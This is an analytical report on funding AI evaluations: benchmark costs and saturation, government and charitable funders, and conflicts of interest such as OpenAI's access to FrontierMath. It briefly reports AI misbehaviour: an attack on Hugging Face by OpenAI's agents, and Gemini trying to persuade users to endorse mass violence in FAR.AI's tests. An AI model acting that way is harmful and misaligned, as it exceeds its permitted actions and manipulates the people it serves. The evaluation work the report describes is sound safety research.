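| Writing | $150,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Review | $50,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Human baseline | $5,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Computing | $15,000 | $398,000 | $7,125,000 |
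| Staff | $300,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Security | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $570,000 | $1,568,000 | $9,725,000 |
| Computing as a share of the total | 3% | 25% | 73% |

Only the prices per attempt come from published runs. The hours, salaries and security costs are guesses, although $800 to write and review a short question is close to the average prize in Humanity's Last Exam. Assuming that all ten systems cost as much as the most expensive Claude model is pessimistic for the two cheaper versions.

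For short questions, most of the money goes to people, and doubling the number of attempts would add only $15,000. For medium tasks, writing, staff and computing cost similar amounts. For long tasks, computing takes nearly three quarters of the budget, which helps explain why PaperBench has 20 papers rather than 500. Cutting the long test to 50 tasks would reduce computing costs to about $710,000 a year. But with one attempt per task, the margin of error at 50% accuracy would widen from about 4 percentage points to 14.

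The evaluator also needs the full building cost before it can test anything. That is $410,000 for the short questions, $1.34 million for the medium tasks and $4.2 million for the long ones.

### How long a test lasts

The two-year life is a guess too, and it matters a lot. A test reaches saturation when the best systems score too close together for it to separate them, and their scores are near the highest the test seems to allow. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from AI companies' reports and widely cited papers. For each benchmark they compared the best score with the fifth best:

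*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when all five scores differ by no more than the noise. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on an unusual formula for the standard error. To stop the largest tests from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 500 questions counts as having about 22. If the best system scores 90% on that test and the fifth best 85%, the saturation index is 0.77, which is classed as high. With all 500 questions counted, it would be 0.003, or very low. When they tried the ordinary count, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The ordering is therefore much more reliable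 than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise test makers not to rely on secrecy to make a test last. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the saturation rate among private tests in general could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study is therefore too small to rule out a large effect of secrecy on how long a test lasts.

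Age and size were the factors most consistently linked with saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend wasn't statistically significant. Part of the link with size comes from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks curated by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. The ARC puzzles were one example, but even their second version was nearly solved by the end of the 2026 contest.

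A simple calculation gives a better reason to expect that secrecy will extend a test's life only slightly. Suppose 20% of the questions leak and a system gets all of them right. If it can solve 10% of the others, it scores 28%, almost three times its true score. By the time it can solve 80% of the others, it scores 84%, only 4 points too high. If the best systems gain 40 points a year, the leak shortens the test's life by about five weeks. Keeping the questions secret prevents misleading scores like the 28%, but the test will still become too easy as systems improve.

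An evaluator therefore can't pay for secrecy by planning to replace the test less often. If the test lasts one year instead of two, the yearly cost rises from $570,000 to $775,000 for short questions and from $1.57 million to $2.24 million for medium tasks.

### Humanity's Last Exam after 22 months

In early 2025 the best system on the full exam, OpenAI's o1, scored 8%. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% when Artificial Analysis ran it in June 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scored 74.2% with tools. The gain from 8% to 74.2% averages about 3 points a month.

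The first scores were bound to be low because the organisers had removed questions that the AI systems of the time could answer. The latest model also has the advantage of tools, which o1 didn't have, and the questions have been public since 2025. Still, the exam has little room left to measure improvement. If every answer that experts disputed were wrong, a perfect system would score about 85%, only 10 points above Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis has already switched its index to a refined version, HLE-Diamond.

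### When to retire, renew or release a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the rules for revising or retiring a test while designing it. The rules should include a date or score at which work on the next test begins. If the best score rises 3 points a month, it goes from 60% to 90% in ten months. An evaluator that needs nine months to write and review 500 questions should therefore start on the replacement when the best system reaches about 60%.

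The evaluator should compare the leading systems question by question to find out whether a test still works. If two systems get different marks on 4% of 500 questions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.5 points. It can't reliably rank systems with a smaller gap. When the top scores are also near the ceiling, experts should read the answers still marked wrong. If most of these answers are correct and the answer key is wrong, the systems have mastered the task and the evaluator can retire the test, though it may still be worth running occasionally on smaller, cheaper models.

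If the leading systems all score around 40%, that is a different problem, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The test may have too few questions, a bad grader or a harness that lowers every system's score. Fixing one of these usually costs less than building a new test, and the scores may spread out again as systems improve, even without a fix.

Renewing a test makes sense while some of its questions still separate the best systems. On the assumptions above, replacing 100 of the short questions costs about $82,000. Checking the difficulty of 100 new questions by running older systems on them adds about $8,000 per system with medium agent tasks. Humanity's Last Exam kept some questions private to check for overfitting, and was also renewed through an updated version called HLE-Rolling.

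Releasing a retired test along with every system's answers lets outsiders correct past scores. Because a release can't be undone, the evaluator should hold back dangerous material and any questions it plans to reuse for comparing old scores with new ones. If the next test draws on the same templates or sources, the published questions give developers practice material for it, so the evaluator should change the next test's templates or sources before the release.

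## Paying with government and charitable money

The test budgets above range from $570,000 to nearly $10 million a year. An evaluator can ask governments or charities for that money, which usually have no AI models of their own to sell. But a new minister can cancel a government programme, and some of the largest charitable donors have invested in AI companies.

### Government testing institutes

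Some governments employ testers directly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release, and ministers decide its budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations, although it is a 9% cut before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26.

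The government revised the plan within a year. In October 2026 it promised the institute an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over four years, that would raise the yearly budget to about £90 million.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of NIST, which once refereed DARPA's speech tests. For fiscal 2026, Congress set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research but a maximum of $10 million for CAISI, according to the spending agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11.0 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. The same request would cut the budget for NIST's laboratories by 14%. Congress had not settled CAISI's final figure when Gates and Szakal presented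 the update in June.

The UK institute's planned £60 million is worth about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, or seven times CAISI's budget. The private test with 500 long agent tasks, priced above at $9.7 million a year, would use nearly all of CAISI's budget.

Evaluators at an in-house institute don't have to raise money every year, and they can handle classified material that a charity can't. They still depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) says both institutes do excellent work but operate voluntarily. It adds that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 directing the government to test leading models for hacking ability before release, with up to 30 days of early access.

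Governments also want their own AI industries to succeed. In Gates and Szakal's presentation, the first purpose of CAISI's extra money is to speed up American innovation and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". CAISI's planned work includes testing models for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and analysing leading Chinese models. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents protection from threats and help for British AI firms as parts of one package. A government that wants its own companies to win has less reason than DARPA had to publish a bad result about one of them.

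### Buying evaluations from outsiders

A government without its own testers can hire outside ones. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most capable models, pays METR for technical advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR calls this a small part of its income and gives no figure. Under such a contract, the buyer chooses the subject, and the evaluator has to win another when it ends.

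Contract money can also arrive too late or fall short. The AI Office was due to gain its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and it needed ways to measure whether models manipulate people. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving and runs its own grant funds, used private donations to pay two non-profits to help the office prepare. FAR.AI received $500,000 to develop evaluations for the office's consortium on manipulation, and Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force.

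Charitable money got the work done before the deadline, but the AI Office can't count on a charity to pay again when the tests need replacing. The donors also chose which of the office's many duties to support.

### A grant contest in detail

Governments also award grants through competitions. Innovate UK, the UK's innovation agency, ran one for AI benchmarks called *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, which was open from April 21 to May 29, 2026. It offered at least £4.5 million for projects in health and life sciences or advanced materials. Each project had to cost between £500,000 and £750,000, last six to 12 months and end by August 31, 2027.

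The lead applicant had to be a UK business or a research and technology organisation (a body that does applied research for industry). Universities and charities could take part but not lead. At least one small or medium-sized business had to claim a grant. No partner could account for more than 70% of the project's costs, so an evaluator couldn't apply alone.

The 70% cap limits how much of the project one partner can carry out. A separate rule limits how much of each partner's costs the grant will cover: up to 70% for a small business, 60% for a medium-sized one and 50% for a large one. Universities enter 80% of their full costs and get all of that back. Here is how a £700,000 project could work:

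| Partner | Costs counted | Grant | Must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small business (lead) | £490,000 | £343,000 | £147,000 |
| Medium-sized business | £70,000 | £42,000 | £28,000 |
| University | £140,000 | £140,000 | £35,000 |
| Total | £700,000 | £525,000 | £210,000 |

The small business is at its 70% cap. The university is also at a limit, because research bodies doing non-commercial work can together account for at most 20% of a project's costs. A non-profit evaluator could therefore get at most £150,000, even from the largest project.

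The £4.5 million would pay for eight or nine projects like this one. Innovate UK told applicants that they might have a 10% chance of success. At that rate, if each application takes £10,000 of staff time, applicants spend £100,000 for every grant awarded, about a fifth of the £525,000.

The contest suits a company that wants to build a data business better than it suits an evaluator with a secret test. Applicants had to describe a market and customers, and show that the project would produce intellectual property they could defend. They also had to publish the benchmark's questions and a harness that anyone could use. The larger dataset behind the benchmark could stay under licence, so a winner could perhaps set aside a random part of it as a held-out test. The winner would have to do this before selling any of the data, because Innovate UK wanted these datasets to be used to train new models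 as well as to test models.

The 70% cap doesn't make a benchmark independent either. A UK business of any size could lead, including an AI developer, and a partner with 70% of the work can easily control the result. The cap does ensure that someone else is involved who could object.

Innovate UK could revoke a project's funding decision without notice if the government withdrew support for the programme. The grants also end within a year, and the scheme doesn't cover the cost of running a benchmark after that. The budgets above assume a two-year cycle, so a winner would need other money halfway through.

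The AI Security Institute also has a contest, with smaller grants and a subject closer to safety evaluators' work. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes it as a £5 million fund offering up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25.

### When governments change their minds

Government money is exposed to elections, reorganisations and changes of purpose. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name under the next president. In Britain, DSIT published a four-year plan in October 2025. A year later, the government published a speech by its AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), through the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. By the end of November, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who received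 a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026).

None of this has cut the institute's budget so far. In mid-2026 Founders Pledge warned that political support for the institute had weakened and that the government could quickly dismantle years of work. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and publicity to defend the country's AI safety work. The promise of £120 million followed within months. The warning now looks too gloomy about money, though ministers added the £120 million to a plan within a year and could withdraw it as quickly. CASP, the protein contest, lost its American government grant despite three decades of success.

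The institute's role is less settled than its budget. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. Companies that now cooperate voluntarily may share less with the institute if they expect it to become their regulator. But a regulator could require the access that the institute now has to ask for.

Staffing is another problem. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the institutes "have had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". Berger has reason to think so, since Coefficient funds non-profits that do similar work and hire similar people.

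### Grants from charities

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving that November, invited proposals for better tests of what AI systems can do. It expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $5 million and to last from six months to two years. Anyone could apply, though it held companies to a higher standard. Applicants first sent a short application, which it aimed to answer within two weeks.

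It wanted harder tests of dangerous abilities, research on how to run and interpret tests, and better ways to give outside evaluators secure access to models. A new benchmark had to measure what AI agents could do in areas such as hacking, AI research or evading human control. Its tasks would probably need to challenge world-class experts and take them days.

The call expected authors to keep a representative private set out of the published benchmark and to measure the difference between public and private scores, almost the opposite of Innovate UK's later secrecy rule. A two-year grant of $5 million would have covered the 500 medium agent tasks in the budgets above, at about $3.1 million, but only a quarter of the cost of the long ones. Tests with no link to catastrophic risk didn't qualify, however well designed.

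Charitable grants from an earlier Open Philanthropy call, in November 2023, supported Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and LAB-Bench, a test of biology skills. The British and American government institutes used both when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But by early 2025 a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so someone soon had to fund harder questions.

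Coefficient's giving has since grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Most of this isn't for evaluation, but a renewal for Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks among other things, came to $68 million over three years. That is nearly $23 million a year, about twice CAISI's whole budget. (Epoch also earns money from AI companies.)

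A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. This process is a big advantage for an evaluator who urgently needs to build a test, but it also means two people can decide whether the test gets built.

Founders Pledge works on a much smaller scale. In the first half of 2026 it made five AI grants worth about $1.16 million in total, and three of them, worth $763,000, were for evaluation. Two of those three were for work with the EU. The third gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 people that created a standard format for reporting test results. CAISI has adopted the format, and the grant pays for a public dashboard that uses it.

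FAR.AI had already shown what a small evaluator can achieve. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when directly asked to do so. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

| Source | Who decides | Size | How long it lasts | What the evaluator depends on |
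|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | £60m a year planned, plus £120m | Planned to 2029/30 | Political support, voluntary access to models |
| CAISI | Congress and the president | $11m in fiscal 2026 | One year at a time | Yearly budget votes, national priorities |
| Innovate UK contest | Innovate UK, advised by assessors | Projects of £500,000–£750,000 | 6–12 months | Business partners, government policy |
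| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | The funder's staff | $200,000–$5m | 6 months to 2 years | The funder's view of which risks matter |
| Founders Pledge, early 2026 | The fund's staff | $63,000–$500,000 for evaluation | Six months for Apart Research | Finding another donor afterwards |

### How METR pays for its work

METR has tried to combine many of these sources without taking cash from AI companies. Its first large award came in 2024 from the Audacious Project, which brings wealthy donors together to fund a few big projects each year. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the donors committed about $38 million to Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

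That money doesn't last long when AI companies compete to hire the same people. METR lists about 30 technical and operations staff. If each costs $300,000 a year, which is a guess, $17 million would pay them for a little under two years. In a 2025 appeal for donations, METR said hiring was the main limit on its research, and fundraising partly limited hiring because AI companies' pay had risen so much.

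METR's supporters now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool many donors' money. The UK's AI Security Institute also gives it money. METR doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though it says it has many others. With this many donors, METR could probably survive losing any one of them, but raising money this way takes more work than getting a single large grant.

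METR has become much stricter about gifts from AI companies' staff. In 2025 it was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. By March 2026 it was telling Transformer, for the article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions. It added that it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

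The current wording also covers an employee who tells a charitable fund where to send money, but it doesn't mention former employees or investors, who may own just as many shares. The rule is still expensive for METR, because it excludes Anthropic's staff just as many of them are becoming rich enough to make large gifts.

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models for its research and engineering as well as its tests. The amounts are large. The $600,000 worth of computing stolen from METR in 2026 came from free credits. In the budgets above, computing for 500 medium agent tasks costs about $400,000 a year, and an evaluator might have to find that sum at short notice if a company withdrew its credits. METR could use donors' money to buy access to released models, but not to unreleased ones.

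### A few donors and their shares

Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, had assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. It has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains. Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

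Coefficient Giving's share of the field's money is uncertain. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that donors gave about 20 times as much to fighting climate change as they gave to AI safety in 2024. It cites a climate figure of $9 billion to $15 billion a year, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37% of that. The true share may be higher, since the $168 million might leave out some grants for AI policy. Coefficient's giving has also grown about sixfold since then. Whatever the exact share, one funder's mistakes can hold back the whole field, and Coefficient admits that it was slow to increase its funding for technical safety research.

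Moskovitz and Tuna were also among Anthropic's earliest investors, and Moskovitz attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. The most reliable account of their stake is a *New York Times* article from the day Anthropic went public, which Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. A spokesman for the couple told the newspaper that they had moved the stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, but he declined to name the non-profit. The stake was worth billions of dollars by November 2026.

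The holder could be Good Ventures, but the couple haven't confirmed that, and the foundation's published accounts run only to 2024, before the transfer. The couple no longer profit personally, but the charity's budget can still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Until the charity is named, outsiders can't check whether it funds the people who test Anthropic's models.

More charitable money is coming. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In March, Transformer had valued the same promise at $37.8 billion. Many employees also plan to give, but most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027.

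The technology news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Suppose a fund holds half its assets in one AI company's shares and gives away 10% of its assets each year. If those shares fall by 60%, the fund's assets fall by 30%, and so do its grants. An evaluator that got all its income from the fund would lose 30% of its budget, while one that got 40% of its income from the fund would lose 12%. An evaluator whose published findings caused the fall would therefore reduce its own funding.

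Transformer reports several other criticisms. Donors from the AI industry may prefer to fund evaluators who make their companies look responsible, rather than campaigners who want to stop them. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Many evaluators also share a philosophy and a social circle with Anthropic's staff, so they could overlook the same risks without any donor asking them to. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.

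### What the funders and evaluators reply

"We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith. He doesn't think Coefficient has the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as the people involved. He also argues that organisations such as Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, would not exist without charitable money. That is a good reason to value the money, but it is weak evidence of independence from Anthropic, because the investigation was into OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

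Moskovitz replies that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and he says that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A donor trying to protect the value of his shares would be unlikely to say that in public on the day they started trading. But his statement shows little about how his money affects which evaluators are funded, since Coefficient's staff do most of the choosing.

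Coefficient largely agrees with its critics about the concentration of funding. It wrote in 2025 that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of AI safety funding, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single donor, so each new dollar from elsewhere can let them accept about one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient sometimes offers formal matching grants for the same purpose. By its own estimate, made in an appeal for money, outside donors who take its advice can do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' next AI grant would. But a donor who follows that advice gives grantees another source of money without adding an independent judgment about what to fund.

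METR refuses the money most likely to cause suspicion and raises the rest from many sources. Other organizations have set different limits. When Transformer checked in March 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from AI companies' staff.

Transformer cites no case in which a donor changed or suppressed an evaluator's findings. This is only partly reassuring, because donors would mostly exert influence by leaving some tests unfunded. Funders could make such influence easier to detect by publishing rejected proposals, with the applicants' consent, and by disclosing their holdings in the companies their grantees test.

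## Paying with money from AI companies and investors

AI companies need tests of their models and can easily afford them, and investors have recently put nearly $300 million into two firms that sell evaluations. But an evaluator that takes this money may have to show the payer its questions, or may be lenient with a customer it wants to keep. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-documented example.

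### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Epoch AI built a pilot version of FrontierMath with money from the investor Nat Friedman, then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark. OpenAI agreed to pay and commissioned 300 problems. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published by Epoch AI, describes the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and had all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

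More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems and signed agreements to keep them confidential. Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, admits in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported that it solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's role became public the same day, through a line in Epoch's updated paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not explain who owned the problems and who had the solutions until January 2025, after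 critics raised the matter online.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch then said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch had kept a separate set for independent tests. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing that set. When OpenAI announced o3's score, nobody could yet check it on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

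### The failure to disclose

There is a strong case against the secrecy even if OpenAI misused nothing. Some mathematicians might have refused to write problems, or asked for more money, if they had known the problems were for an AI company. Readers who saw o3's score could not have known that its developer had the answers. The contract also let the company being measured decide when readers would learn a fact they needed to judge its score. Epoch asked for permission to disclose before the November launch but received it only in time for the o3 announcement.

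An evaluator can most easily refuse such a clause before signing. Epoch has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to name the funders of any benchmark it releases. It has also committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

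### Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

The evidence on this question is much weaker. OpenAI has said that it did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, treated this gap as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have scored higher because it used better software around the model, more computing or a different set of problems, since it tested on 180 and Epoch on 290.

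The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. The released model scored 10%, solving about 29 of Epoch's 290 problems. Even if OpenAI's 180 problems had included all 29, plus ten that Epoch had since made public, solving them all would have given a score of only 22%. But the version OpenAI tested in December used more computing than the one it released, which could explain the difference without a leak.

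A more direct check is to compare scores on problems that OpenAI had with scores on problems it didn't have. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the access terms in early 2026. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a harder set, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. The table combines scores from that announcement and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

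| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, the models did worse on the problems OpenAI had than on the hidden ones. They should have done better if they had learned the solutions, so Epoch reasonably described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". But if the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The hidden problems may well be easier, which could mask a benefit from access. Epoch could check whether they are easier by publishing the same comparison for Google's and Anthropic's models, since neither company has either group of problems.

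On Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction a leak would produce, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true 10-point gap would take about 390 problems in each group, and Epoch had held back only 53 solutions. Holding back solutions also protects a test less than hiding the problems does. If a mathematician needs ten hours for each problem and charges $100 an hour, a company that has the questions can pay $53,000 to have all 53 solved.

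Faulty problems probably distorted the scores more than OpenAI's access did. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. If correct solutions to a third of the problems had all been marked wrong, a model that solved 75% of the rest would have scored 50%. By comparison, if access explained the whole 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3, it would have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score by about 8 points.

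The audit also allows a better check for leaks. A model that gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key may have seen the key. Some wrong answers come from mistakes that anyone might make, so Epoch would have to compare OpenAI's models with other companies' models on the same problems. Epoch has the old keys and could run this check on answers it has already collected.

### Epoch's accounts

Epoch AI's *Funders* shows how an evaluator can mix charitable and commercial money. The largest donation listed is $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about a third of the three-year, $68 million renewal. Coefficient has given $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022.

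Epoch also lists its work with outside organisations. For OpenAI, it built FrontierMath, carried out the 2026 audit and supplied software for a newer benchmark. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and it ran a small benchmark pilot with Anthropic in 2024. Its other clients include the EU AI Office, the UK government and investment firms.

Epoch gives no amounts for this work, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income comes from companies whose models it tests. FAR.AI, the non-profit that tested Gemini for manipulation, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. Epoch lists almost $27 million in donations for 2026, so it could take nearly $3 million from developers that year and still meet the same cap. Losing OpenAI as a client would probably hurt Epoch much less now than in 2024, when Coefficient's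 donation was $4.1 million.

Epoch asks six questions before it accepts work:

- Will the partner make important decisions that affect AI?
- Will the project help Epoch to understand AI better?
- Will the results be public?
- Will Epoch have full editorial independence over what it publishes?
- Can it learn from the partner?
- Is the price at least what an industry consultant would charge?

It spends any profit mainly on public research. The question about editorial independence, which does the most to prevent leniency, was not on the list that Sevilla published in June 2025. None of the six questions covers whether the partner's own models are being tested.

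xAI's Grok 4 is a useful test of that independence. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate the model in 2025 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2% on Tier 4, although technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems. Since Epoch generally marked those answers wrong, the published score may have been too harsh on a paying customer. One unflattering result can't show how Epoch would treat a larger client, but it is better evidence than a promise.

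Leniency can also be accidental. In January 2026, Epoch found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. Every model whose score rose as a result came from OpenAI. The correction seems fair, because Epoch re-graded earlier answers to one problem and, for the other, reran all models that had scored above 10%. But an evaluator that examines one company's wrong answers more closely than others' will find more mistakes that lowered that company's scores, even if it applies each correction to everyone.

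Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it another financial interest in the industry. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but Epoch doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether it owns shares in a company whose models it tests.

Epoch AI's newest benchmark has better terms than the original FrontierMath. *About FrontierMath* describes it as a set of unsolved mathematical problems, launched in July 2026, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch alone owns the benchmark and will sell access to the checking programs to anyone, which helps to pay the mathematicians. No answer key can leak, because nobody knows the answers. At launch OpenAI was the only buyer, so other AI companies did not yet have the same access.

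### Grants and fees from developers

Epoch's contracts are one of several ways an evaluator can take money from AI companies and investors. These arrangements differ in who the customer is and in what keeps the evaluator honest.

| Arrangement | Customer | Reason to be lenient | What restrains the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer commissions a test | One developer | Further commissions | Problems the developer can't see, and a right to publish |
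| A developer's grant programme | One developer | Another grant, or a buyout | Use of the test by outsiders |
| A membership body | Companies whose products it tests | Members want a standard they can all meet | Members compete with each other |
| Grants from a data vendor | A firm that sells to developers | The vendor's interest in which skills get tested | Public questions and code |
| A company that sells evaluations | Developers, and businesses choosing a model | Repeat business and fast growth | Buyers who need accurate results |

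Anthropic opened a grant programme in July 2024. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* gives first priority to tests for the safety levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic also asked for tens of thousands of new science questions and for tools that let experts write tests without programming. Applicants could get advice from Anthropic's specialists, including its Finetuning team, which helps train the models.

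Anthropic needs accurate tests to know when a model has become dangerous. But finding a dangerous ability can trigger expensive safeguards, so the company has a reason to prefer a test that finds it later. Anthropic writes that when models have done very well on a safety test, experts have usually decided the result wasn't enough to worry them. That may just be because realistic tests are hard to write. Still, before testing any model, a grantee should get the funder to agree in writing on what score would count as a warning.

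The call asks for questions that aren't in training data, but it doesn't say whether grantees may keep the questions from Anthropic. Without that right, a grantee can produce a test that is held out from every developer except the one that paid for it, as Epoch did. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* notes that Anthropic had not made clear how it would share the results with the rest of the industry. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches grants for developing new AI benchmark* reports that Anthropic was interested in investing in the most promising projects or buying them. An evaluator that hopes to be bought has a strong reason to please the buyer, and it is no longer independent after the sale.

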